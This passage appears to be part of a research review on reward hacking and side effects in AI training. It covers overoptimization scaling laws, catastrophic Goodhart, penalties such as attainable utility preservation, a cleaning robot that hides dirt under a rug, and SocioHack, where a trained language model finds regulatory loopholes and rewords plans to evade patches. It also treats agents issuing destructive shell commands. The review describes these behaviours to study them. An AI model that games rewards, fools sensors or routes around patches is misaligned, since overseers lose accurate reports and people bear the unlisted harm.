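The number α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly they wear off. The best place to stop is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results of a search of 60,000.

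Gao and colleagues also explain why ordinary noise can't account for the fall in gold reward. If a reward model's score were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, each gain in the score would be split between the two in proportion to their variances. The gold reward would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall. Likewise, searching among the robot's ordinary behaviors moves unlisted harm steadily in one direction, and only the loophole reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, a model that has learned that longer answers tend to be better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

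Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall in gold reward. Penalizing KL distance did not improve the gold reward at any given distance and had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also warn that their formulas may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

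These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided up to 300,000 comparisons, and they trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

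√min(ln M, K)

M is the number of comparisons, and K is how far the developers allow the policy to move, measured by KL divergence. The formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results. Once K passes about ln M, letting the policy move farther brings no more true reward and risks reducing it. More data helps slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the ceiling on true reward by only about 41 percent.

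Researchers disagree about whether the true reward must eventually fall. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, draws on an earlier study to say that the true reward inevitably rises and then declines for a broad class of methods that select among outputs. Wahi reads the same study as describing several possible patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. His counterexample is a proxy reward that overstates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks answers perfectly, so no amount of selection can do harm. This supports the weaker claim that whether the true reward falls depends on which answers the proxy overrates and whether the search reaches them.

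All these results concern flawed rewards. They apply best when designers learn a cost from human judgments, as some would do with a collection of patches, and less well when designers use a fixed list. More comparisons improve a learned reward partly because the judges can react to anything they dislike in an answer. More data on a fixed list covers only the hazards already on it, so recording more broken vases would not teach a robot about fire doors.

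### Staying close to known behavior

If a flawed reward is reliable only near familiar behavior, designers can penalize the agent for straying. Laidlaw and colleagues, who defined a correlated proxy by its correlation with the true reward under a base policy, also proved how much that correlation is worth. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then:

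true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in how often it visits each state and action. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has gained 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy visits.

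This suggests maximizing the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², which penalizes loopholes heavily. Raising the fire-door strategy from 1 in 1,000 to 63 percent contributes about 400 to χ². With r = 0.8, the robot's proxy score would have to rise by 12 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The same change adds only about 4 nats to KL, which grows much more slowly as a behavior becomes more common.

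Laidlaw and colleagues also measure an agent's distance from the base policy by the situations it reaches, not just the actions it chooses in each. In their blood-glucose simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions, but over time it took the patient far outside the healthy range. The base policy's true reward was −72.6 thousand. Penalizing differences in actions could not improve on that, but penalizing differences in situations and actions together raised it to −47.6 thousand. Without any distance penalty, true reward fell to −599 thousand. The pattern was similar in traffic control, where the combined penalty roughly halved the base policy's losses, and the policy trained without a penalty lost about 25 times as much as the base policy.

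These figures come from the best penalty size for each method, which the researchers could find because they had the true reward. A designer who doesn't know the unlisted harm can't choose the penalty size this way, and the theoretical formula for it uses r, which nobody can calculate without the true reward. Liu and colleagues' robust optimization method, which builds on the same definition, also starts from a proxy with a known correlation. If the robot already blocked exits before the vase penalty was added, staying close to that base policy would preserve the harm. Penalizing departures from the base policy also discourages unfamiliar improvements as strongly as unfamiliar harms.

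A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits selection directly by picking at random from, say, the top 10 percent of candidates instead of taking the best. In the example with λ = 1, the fire-door strategy is 1 in 1,000 candidates, so it makes up 1 percent of the top tenth, however many candidates the robot searches. Average unlisted harm would stay at about −0.2, the same as for the best of 10. The robot would earn a lower return, because it treats all the candidates in the top tenth alike. The protection also depends on the loophole being rare. If the starting policy used the loophole once in 20 tries, that strategy would make up half of the top tenth.

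### Errors with heavy tails

How much a distance limit helps depends on how often extreme errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a flawed reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, as it does for financial returns. It shrinks much faster in the normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

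An agent whose reward is heavy-tailed under its starting policy can raise its average reward by any amount with almost no KL divergence from that policy. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³, so that a reward above 10,000 has a probability of one in a trillion. A policy that produces such rewards once in 1,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before raises the average by more than 10, with a KL divergence of only about 0.02 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with unit variance, a rise of 10 would require 50 nats. The rare enormous rewards could all be errors, in which case the true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

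They prove only that such policies exist, and they expect training will often not find them. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also relate the outcome to the tail of the error. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

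Kwa and colleagues then checked two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked light-tailed on most tests. They also searched for text with extreme scores, but the text they found was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence. Doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. They could not search every possible text, so heavier tails may still exist.

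This does not explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed, independent errors should not produce one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, and that the answers the reward model overrates also tend to be worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) does not assume independence, and in one of its cases the true goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so light tails alone do not rule out a fall.

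The delivery robot is fairly safe from this kind of failure. It can make only so many deliveries in a shift, which limits its return, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The result matters more for an agent such as a stock trader, whose profits can be heavy-tailed. A cap on KL would do little to keep the trader from a rare, hugely profitable strategy that does unlisted harm, whatever the penalty for listed harm.

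### From a flawed reward to a list of hazards

A constrained agent's objective is a flawed reward. With the earlier costs h1 for broken vases and h2 for blocked exits, the true value of a behavior is R − h1·x1 − h2·x2, while the agent maximizes R − λx1. If λ equals h1, the agent's score overstates the true value by exactly h2·x2, the cost of the unlisted harm. The flawed-reward results therefore apply to hazard lists to some extent, but assuming that the error is independent of the true value is a poor fit here. The unlisted harm increases the error and lowers the true value by the same amount, so the two normally move in opposite directions.

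Neither these results nor the theorem about omitted attributes shows whether the penalty itself raised the harm. In the fire-door example, unlisted harm also rose for the unpenalized robot, from +0.6 when it searched 10 candidates to +2.5 when it searched 1,000. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that constrained training can prevent misbehavior, but they doubt it solves the problem. They think it moves the difficulty from writing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights.

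Evidence of severe harm from these failures is also limited so far. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes the documented cases of agents exploiting flawed rewards as typically benign, though it focuses on what more capable agents might do.

An evaluator of a hazard list should compare a penalized robot with an unpenalized one at each of several search strengths. In the example, comparisons at 100 and 1,000 candidates lead to opposite conclusions about the same penalty. The sudden changes that Pan and colleagues saw suggest that a trend across weak agents may not predict what stronger ones do, so at least one comparison should use robots as strong as the one the owners plan to use.

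## Experiments with agents in simulated worlds

A simulator records everything that happens inside it, so researchers can count harms that agents were not penalized for in training. Some experiments do this, but others count only the penalized harms.

### A robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) uses a simulated world small enough to list every way of cheating in it. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, of which four are dirty and one holds a disposal bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt, carry one unit at a time and empty itself at the bin. It can also cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, excluding the bin, so its reading starts at 20 and can reach 24. The robot earns reward when the reading rises. Its true score, which is not used in training, is the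 number of units of dirt it puts in the bin.

The sensor reading rises as soon as dirt leaves a cell or disappears under a rug, so hiding dirt raises it as much as removing dirt and takes much less work. Osei confirmed this with two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The policy that covered dirt reached a reading of 24 every time and delivered nothing, while the policy that took dirt to the bin averaged a reading of 23.9 and 3.6 deliveries. A neural network was then trained on the sensor reading for 500 episodes of 40 steps. It ended with a reading of 23 and a true score of 0, having used the rug twice.

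Osei next listed two hazards: using the rug and carrying dirt when the episode ends. The robot lost 2 points for each, twice what it earned when the reading rose by one. The penalized robot also reached a reading of 23, but it never used the rug and it delivered two of the four units. It was still penalized once.

The two penalties cover every way of fooling the sensor, because in this world:

sensor gain = true gain + cost

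The table shows why, for each thing that can happen to a unit of dirt.

| Outcome for one unit of dirt | Sensor gain | True gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Still on board at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row the sensor gain equals the sum of the other two numbers, so the equation holds for any policy in any episode. Osei's proof covers the first three rows, and dirt left on the floor adds nothing to either side. The cost is therefore exactly the amount by which the sensor overstates the cleaning. If a designer ended the episode or blocked the offending actions once the robot had incurred K costs, deliveries could never fall more than K short of the sensor gain. Unlike a limit on the average cost, this guarantee would hold in every episode, though Osei did not train a robot this way.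 The list covers every way of fooling the sensor but not other failures, since a robot that never moved would incur no cost and clean nothing.

Osei's figures are inconsistent. The penalized robot gained 3 on the sensor, made 2 deliveries and incurred 1 cost. Since it never used the rug, it must have ended the episode with dirt on board, although Osei reports that it abandoned none. The unpenalized robot also finished at 23, a gain of 3, but Osei gives the gain as 2. It probably had a unit on board as well. The main result still holds, because the unpenalized robot made no deliveries in either case.

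The way the second penalty works may explain the undelivered unit. The network's input includes the grid, the robot's position and whether it is carrying dirt, but not the time, so the robot can't tell when the episode is about to end. Training also discounts later rewards by 5 percent per step, so a penalty of 2 that lies 14 steps ahead counts for slightly less than the 1 point for picking up the dirt. Delivering is still the better choice, since the bin is never more than eight moves away, but the discount weakens the incentive. Osei attributes the unfinished cleaning to inefficient training, in which the robot moved back and forth near the edges of the grid.

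The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties. Osei gave the penalized robot 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch, because random exploration rarely leads a robot to collect dirt and then empty it into the bin. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its true score fell back toward that of the unpenalized robot. The penalized robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. A robot trained with the demonstrations but no penalties would show how much each contributed. Both robots used one fixed layout throughout, and Osei makes no claim about other layouts.

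### Removing one penalty

Suppose that Osei had listed only the rug. Dirt on board at the end would then be an unlisted harm, and the equation would become:

sensor gain = deliveries + rugs used + units on board at the end

A heavy enough penalty stops the robot from using the rug. Its sensor gain can then exceed its deliveries only by the one unit it may be carrying at the end, because it can hold only one unit and must deliver it to the bin before it can raise the reading again.

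A robot that reaches the highest reading, 24, must therefore deliver at least three of the four units. The fourth earns its point when the robot picks it up, and the robot gains nothing more by delivering it. Without the penalty, the robot could have covered all four. The penalty on rugs would thus prevent up to four hidden units and leave at most one undelivered, a displacement rate of about 1 in 4.

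The size of the robot's tank sets the cap. If the tank held four units, the robot could vacuum up all the dirt and never visit the bin, with a reading of 24 and a true score of 0, just as if it had used rugs. In general, the shortfall can reach the capacity of the tank or the number of dirty cells, whichever is smaller. Leaving the same hazard off the list can therefore lose one delivery or all four, depending on the tank's capacity, which the list doesn't include. As in Pan and colleagues' traffic task, a more capable agent can cheat in ways a weaker one cannot.

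### Familiar hazards and new ones

Osei's robot never left the layout it had trained on, but two older projects examined caution in unfamiliar settings. Kenton and colleagues (2019) studied agents that had trained on only a few gridworlds. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues (2017) used a "blocker", a program that learns from known catastrophes to stop an agent before it causes one, and considered what happens when the blocker meets catastrophes it hasn't learned from.

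For the delivery robot, a new map would be a second office with the vases in different places. This tests whether the robot has learned to recognize vases or has only memorized a safe path. A new kind of catastrophe is a harder test, because the robot would have to avoid something it was never penalized for, such as knocking over a glass sculpture.

An evaluator should report the two tests separately. If the robot breaks vases in the second office, the penalty has failed even for the listed harm, and a longer list may not help. If it avoids breaking the vases but breaks the sculpture, the designers could add sculptures to the list or try to train broader caution directly.

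### Penalizing changes in what the agent could do

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained agents to be cautious without naming any hazard. Their first author is the same Turner who later argued that trained agents need not seek reward. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a second, arbitrary goal and penalizes any action that changes how well the agent could pursue it:

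R(s, a) − λ·|Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

R is the ordinary task reward. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for the second goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent never has to pursue the second goal, because the penalty only compares the reward it could expect for that goal after the action with what it could expect after doing nothing.

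Suppose the delivery robot's second goal is to see as much yellow as possible. If it stands still, it could expect 5.0 points from that goal, but breaking a vase of yellow tulips would reduce this to 4.2. With λ at 0.1, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.08 points. An action that raised the expected points to 5.8 would receive the same penalty, so the penalty also discourages the robot from gaining new abilities. Breaking vases tends to lower its prospects for many other goals too, so an arbitrary second goal might be enough to discourage it.

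The researchers tested the method in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells come alive or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent earns reward for building gray patterns in marked areas or removing red cells. Green patterns also grow in the world, but disturbing them does not change the task reward. Damage to them is therefore an unlisted harm, which the researchers measured separately by comparing the final pattern with what would have grown without the agent.

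To choose the second goal, the researchers let an agent wander at random for 100,000 steps. They then trained a network to compress what it had seen into a single number, which became the goal. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this goal and nearly four million learning the real task under the penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent learned the same tasks with no penalty.

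| Task in SafeLife | Damage to green cells, relative to the unpenalized agent | Task return, relative to the unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns in a static world with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells in a static world | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

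Unlisted harm fell in all four tasks. Inaction can't explain the results in three of them, because the penalized agent earned about as much return as the agent it was compared with, or more. In the last task, damage per unit of return fell to about 35 percent of the unpenalized agent's level, which meets the definition of general caution if return is a fair measure of completed work. The penalty had a drawback in the task with more green cells, where the penalized agent earned less and its episodes averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472.

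The table makes the size of the benefit look more certain than it is. In separate runs on the easiest task, agents with the same settings did just over half as much damage as the unpenalized agent, rather than 28 percent as much, and earned 98 percent of its return. The main comparison also tested agents in the same eight environments they had trained in. Damage tended to rise with more environments, although every version of the method still did less damage than the unpenalized agent. One version reduced damage substantially without losing return even when every episode took place in a new environment, which is good evidence that its caution did not depend on memorized maps.

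At a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. The useful range was therefore narrow, and a designer who couldn't measure the unlisted harm would have to choose λ mainly from the task return.

Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state. In the static worlds, it protected green cells well, and better than their own method in two of the tasks, but agents under this penalty earned less. In the world where new cells appeared at random, they wandered erratically and usually earned nothing. The total amount of change is a good guide to the damage an agent has done when only the agent changes the world, but when the world also changes by itself, the agent loses points for changes it didn't cause.

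They suspect that their own penalty works because destroying a pattern reduces what an agent could achieve for many goals, including the arbitrary one. If they're right, this is the kind of common cause that the argument for correlated harms needs. But they scored only one kind of side effect, so the experiment doesn't establish that the agents would avoid harms unlike destroying patterns.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

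Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want other things done later in the same place. Their agent earns an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Leaving out a factor for timing, the extra reward in a given state is:

β × the average of γ^N over all possible future goals

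N is the number of steps the agent would need to reach a goal, and γ is slightly below 1, so distant goals count for less and unreachable ones count for nothing. β sets the weight of future tasks against the current one. The researchers used the highest β at which the agent still completed its current task, which rules out the simplest form of inaction, not doing the task at all.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a goal such as putting flowers in a vase counts for 0.77 if the robot could reach it in five steps, and for nothing if the robot breaks the vase. If the robot instead leaves a trolley at a fire exit, returning the trolley to its bay might take six steps rather than five, which lowers the value of that goal from 0.77 to 0.74. Counting only these two goals, the penalty for blocking the exit is a twentieth of the penalty for breaking the vase, although the blocked exit could kill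 someone before the trolley is moved.

Attainable utility preservation has the same weakness, since Turner and colleagues show that it only lightly penalizes actions that are easy to reverse. Both methods therefore discourage many kinds of lasting damage but offer little protection against temporary dangers. A designer could cover both kinds of harm by adding to either method penalties for a short list of temporary hazards, such as blocked exits.

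The extra reward can also make the agent interfere with people. If someone is eating, for example, the agent gains by taking the food away, because future tasks that involve the food will be impossible once it is eaten. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues give the agent credit only for future tasks that would also have been achievable if it had done nothing. The food would have been eaten anyway, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. They prove that this removes any incentive to interfere in a world without chance events.

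Whether an agent prevents delayed harm can depend on the starting point of the comparison. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to leave a house to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Some methods, including attainable utility preservation, compare each action with doing nothing from that step on. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The vase would then have survived, so the agent gains by closing the door.

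"Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks" reports tests in small gridworlds of a reward for keeping future tasks achievable. An agent rewarded only for keeping its starting state reachable failed to avoid side effects when the task itself required something irreversible. For example, an agent that must break eggs to make an omelette can no longer return to its starting state, so it would lose no further reward by setting the kitchen on fire. The future-task reward avoided this problem, but without a comparison to doing nothing, it led the agent to interfere with events in its environment. With the comparison, the agent avoided both side effects and interference.

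These results show that designers can train caution about harms they haven't named, at least in worlds where the agent can work out which states it could reach. Designers still have to decide what counts as doing nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues leave as an open problem. The choice is especially awkward when a delivery robot is halfway through a doorway, because stopping there would block the way.

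### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, deals with hazards the designer did not foresee. The usual example is a robot that meets lava its designer never considered. Leike and colleagues describe the method as Bayesian. The agent treats the reward its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted, and it avoids risks where that evidence is ambiguous.

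An invented calculation shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose that crossing an unfamiliar red surface saves the robot 2 points. The designers wrote its reward for a map without such a surface, so that reward gives no information about it. The surface itself might be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, with equal probability. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward expects to gain 2 points by crossing, and crosses. A cautious robot judges each route by its worst case, which is 2 − 10 = −8 for crossing, and goes around. The detour prevents a disaster if the surface is lava but wastes 2 points if it is carpet.

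To avoid the lava, the robot needs both uncertainty and a cautious rule for acting on it. A stricter rule also makes the robot avoid more harmless things that are new to it. Leike and colleagues consider the early results on toy problems promising, but they say it would take more work to find a rule that generalizes well and still lets the agent find near-optimal solutions.

The method also handles new hazards better than overlooked ones. If there was no lava when the designers wrote the reward, the robot can infer nothing about lava from its absence from their list. But fire exits were in the office all along, so a robot that assumes its designers wrote a good reward for that office may conclude that blocking exits is acceptable because they did not penalize it.

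An expert's behavior can supply the missing evidence, as with the porter who never leaves trolleys at the exits. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* compares several methods that learn this way by their cost in Safety-Gymnasium. In one task, the paper's own method, SafeQIL, cut the cost by 76 percent relative to an unconstrained agent, but the spread of its results was as large as the remaining cost. Another method cut the cost by 88 percent but had a return of −14 and did not solve the task.

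The harm in these experiments partly resembles an unlisted one, because the learner has to infer the constraints. But the expert's demonstrations still contain information about it, which they wouldn't if neither the designers nor the expert had noticed the harm.

### What the benchmarks count

Benchmarks for constrained learning usually report the return and the listed harm that the agents were trained to avoid. Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far each agent exceeded its limit on that harm during training, but this is another measure of the same harm. In their "safety transfer" experiment, they first trained an agent without constraints on the hardest version of a task, then continued its training on that same version with a safe learning method, so the experiment did not test new hazards.

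That experiment is still relevant to penalties that designers add late. In a task where a robot arm reaches for targets, all but one of the methods ended above the budget when they started from an unconstrained agent. In a walking task, agents that started unconstrained made better use of their budget than agents trained under the constraint from the beginning, which were too conservative. Whether an early or late penalty works better therefore depends on the task, at least for the listed harm.

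CRAX already has most of what is needed to test for unlisted harm. The middle level of its *Goal* task contains eight hazard zones that the agent can pass through and eight solid obstacles, with separate cost terms for the two types. An experimenter could penalize only collisions with the obstacles, count visits to the zones, and compare the results with those of an agent trained without any penalty. Penalizing only visits to the zones would be less informative, because the obstacles slow the agent down and so already give it a reason to avoid them.

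The comparison would also have to account for training settings unrelated to harm. In the block-pushing task, Tomilin and colleagues reduced the limit on how much each update can change the policy. This alone raised the return of three constrained methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. If unlisted harm stayed constant, that change would cut harm per unit of return by more than half, and a comparison that ignored the setting would wrongly attribute the improvement to the penalty.

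Researchers now apply constrained learning to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (2025), a prominent example, trains such a model under several cost budgets at once, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). *SafeVLA*'s project page lists five kinds of safety-critical feature in the robot's simulated homes: corners, blind spots, fragile collections, critical points and dangerous equipment.

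Compared with the strongest earlier method, *SafeVLA* reports an 83.58 percent lower cumulative cost and a 3.85 percent higher success rate. The higher success rate makes it unlikely that the agent lowered the cost by doing nothing. The paper also reports that the learned safety behavior generalizes to conditions outside the training distribution. This is evidence that caution about the evaluated hazards can carry over to new settings, but not that it extends to unlisted harms. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robots, conclude that the findings apply to the hazards evaluated and "do not establish safety against untested risks".

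Later work on these models has improved the measurement of inaction more than that of unlisted harm. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) reports success, violations and episode length beside the cost, so that a robot does not look safe just because its episodes ended early. *ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that penalizing average cost leaves some violations in place or makes robots too conservative. Across five benchmarks, its method had a 57 percent lower cost than *SafeVLA* and raised the success rate by 0.13.

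*ShieldVLA* also replaces hand-labeled costs with scores from a vision-language model that judges scenes against a written rubric. The model might respond to hazards that nobody listed individually. But in their physical AI survey, Gao and colleagues warn against using the same learned judge to train and evaluate a robot, because training may exploit the judge's errors. Their example is a robot that makes a cup look clean without cleaning it, much like Osei's robot with its rugs.

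Wider tests can still miss hazards. *RedVLA* (2026) deliberately creates risky situations to expose unsafe behavior, but states that its predefined risks and safety rules limit what it can uncover. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) covers 13 categories of safety problem, including misunderstood instructions, faulty perception and physical contact.

Broad categories like these would suit an experiment that trains on some hazards and tests on others. Researchers could penalize harms from five of the 13 categories, count incidents in the remaining eight, and run the same tasks with an unpenalized robot for comparison. Rare harms would require many trials. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* used 172 episodes per method for its object-fetching task. If an unlisted harm never occurred in 172 independent episodes, its true rate could still be as high as 1.7 percent at 95 percent confidence. If a penalty doubled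 such a harm from 0.5 to 1 percent of episodes, the increase would very probably go unnoticed.

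## Experiments with language models under penalties and patches

A language model acts by writing text, which may be a plan, a program or a command that a computer then runs. It has far more options than a robot on a 25-cell grid, too many to list. When researchers penalize or block one kind of misbehavior, many similar strategies remain available, and experiments are needed to find out whether training leads the model to them.

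### A patch after every loophole

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two come from real regulations whose loopholes regulators later closed. The researchers removed the amendments that closed them and kept these to mark the results. Another 20 are invented and have planted loopholes, and the last 20 retell the invented ones in settings such as a magical academy.

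A language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, receives the rules, its role and a rubric that awards points for outcomes, and then writes a plan. It is not asked to look for loopholes. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and adds up the points. Training runs for ten rounds of six plans. After each round, Gemini writes a patch for every loophole that succeeded and adds it to the list that Qwen receives in the next round.

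A plan that violates a patch gets no reward. Any other plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the highest score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among that round's plans. The reward is therefore highest for a plan that no patch covers and that outscores all earlier plans. These conditions closely match Yudkowsky's premises, since training is a search process, regulations are complicated, and the rubric captures only part of what regulators want.

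On average, the trained model found 61.25 percent of the loopholes that real amendments later closed. For comparison, untrained versions of the same model also wrote 60 plans per system.

| How the model wrote its 60 plans | Share of historical loopholes found |
|---|---|
| No training, no patches, all plans in one pass | 53.75% |
| No training, patches added between rounds | 42.81% |
| Training, patches added between rounds | 61.25% |

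Before any training, the model could describe more than half of the loopholes, perhaps partly because news reports and policy documents had covered them. The untrained model found fewer when shown the patches. The growing list of prohibitions may have made it more careful in general, or the model may have kept writing plans that the list already forbade. Training more than reversed the drop. Liu and colleagues report no model trained without patches, a comparison that would show whether patches redirect a trained model or merely fail to stop it.

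Training helped less consistently in the invented systems, where the untrained model found 60.6 percent of the planted loopholes in one pass and the trained model found 52.1 percent. After the same training, four other models, two from the Qwen 3.5 family and two from Gemma 4, found between 46.25 and 51.88 percent of the historical loopholes. The behavior is therefore not limited to one model, but without results from before training for those four, it is unclear how much of it came from training.

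### Heavier penalties and longer runs

SocioHack's rubric also lists harms, subtracting points for outcomes such as account suspension. Liu and colleagues multiplied these deductions by a penalty weight λ that they varied from 0 to 20. Heavier deductions delayed the first successful loophole but barely lowered the share of historical loopholes the model eventually found. Even at 20 times the original deductions, the model found most of these loopholes.

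The deductions miss any loophole that avoids the listed outcomes. As in the fire-door example, a heavier penalty only makes such a loophole more attractive compared with plans that incur deductions. Ranking also limits the effect of λ, because a larger deduction can't lower a plan that is already last in its round.

This resembles narrow compliance, but the researchers counted loopholes and did not measure the damage each plan would do. It is therefore unclear whether the plans at λ = 20 would cause more or less unlisted harm per completed task than those at λ = 0.

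Limiting how far training moves the model did little better. On three of the regulations, the model found 70 percent of the historical loopholes with no limit and between 67 and 73 percent with a penalty on KL distance from its starting policy. Making its word choices less random was the most effective change, lowering the share to 57 percent. With only three regulations, differences of a few points mean little.

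In five systems, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100. The model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each system, 219 in all, and the second model wrote 198 patches. The model kept finding new loopholes, but they did not become more profitable. The best score came within the first 13 rounds in three systems, and around rounds 36 and 50 in the other two. In four systems, the pass rate in the final round was zero, so the patches were probably stopping most plans by then.

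The nearest-unblocked argument predicts falling scores, because each patch removes the best strategy found so far and the next one usually scores lower. A later loophole that scores low may also do little damage, so the growing count of loopholes doesn't show that harm grew too.

### Patches that leave the scoring alone

Many of the later plans used the same mechanism as earlier ones but were worded to comply with the patches. Liu and colleagues explain that many patches forbade a visible feature of a plan without blocking the mechanism behind it. The rubric still awarded points for the same result, so the model gained by reaching it another way.

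One of the general patterns behind their invented systems is familiar from education policy, where a funder pays schools according to their graduation rate. Suppose 80 of a school's 100 pupils are on course to graduate. If 10 of the others leave early, the rate rises from 80 to 89 percent (80 out of 90), although nobody has learned more. A patch might forbid schools to expel pupils for low marks, but the rate would still rise, and the school would still gain, whenever a struggling pupil left for another reason.

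If the funder divides by everyone who enrolled, the rate stays at 80 percent no matter who leaves. This removes the school's gain from losing pupils instead of adding a penalty, just as the roundabout removes the gain from running a red light. A school could still admit fewer pupils who are likely to struggle, but the new formula covers every way of losing enrolled pupils, including those nobody thought to forbid.

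A broad instruction not to exploit loopholes can work only if the model recognizes them. When Liu and colleagues had the model judge the strategies that training had produced, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative.

The recall figures also depend on the judgment of a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which decided whether each strategy matched a historical amendment. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with the final human verdict on 93, while the two human annotators initially agreed with each other on only 83. The simulator is also simplified, with a short list of actions and fixed consequences. Human annotators accepted about 90 percent of its interpretations of the model's plans.

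The bonus for beating the record probably makes the model move from one loophole to the next faster than people and companies would, since most of them earn no such bonus for finding a new way around a rule. Some evidence suggests that the loopholes are not artifacts of the simulator. In the system based on US drug-patent law, the first problems the model exposed matched those that Congress addressed in 2003 and the Supreme Court in 2013, in that order. This is a single case, and Liu and colleagues call the match in order a tendency, not a guarantee.

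### Penalizing destructive commands

Penalties look much more effective in *RLVP*, where Li and Shi (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Fixed rules detected destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Training penalized the command itself instead of lowering the score of the whole episode, and still rewarded the agent for completing the task. They trained a second agent on the task reward alone. The figures are averages over five runs.

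| | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per episode | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions per episode | About 4 | About 13 |
| Tasks completed | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| Violations per completed task | About 30 | About 7 |

The last row divides violations by the completion rate. Inaction can't explain the improvement, because the penalized agent took about three times as many productive actions. But both agents failed roughly nine tasks in ten, and the difference in completion is within the variation between runs. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about competent agents, which might gain more from a destructive shortcut.

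The table includes only violations that the rules name. In their appendices, Li and Shi add experiments on theorem proving, software repair and customer service, but they again count only the behavior that their rules penalize or reward, leaving out any unlisted harms.

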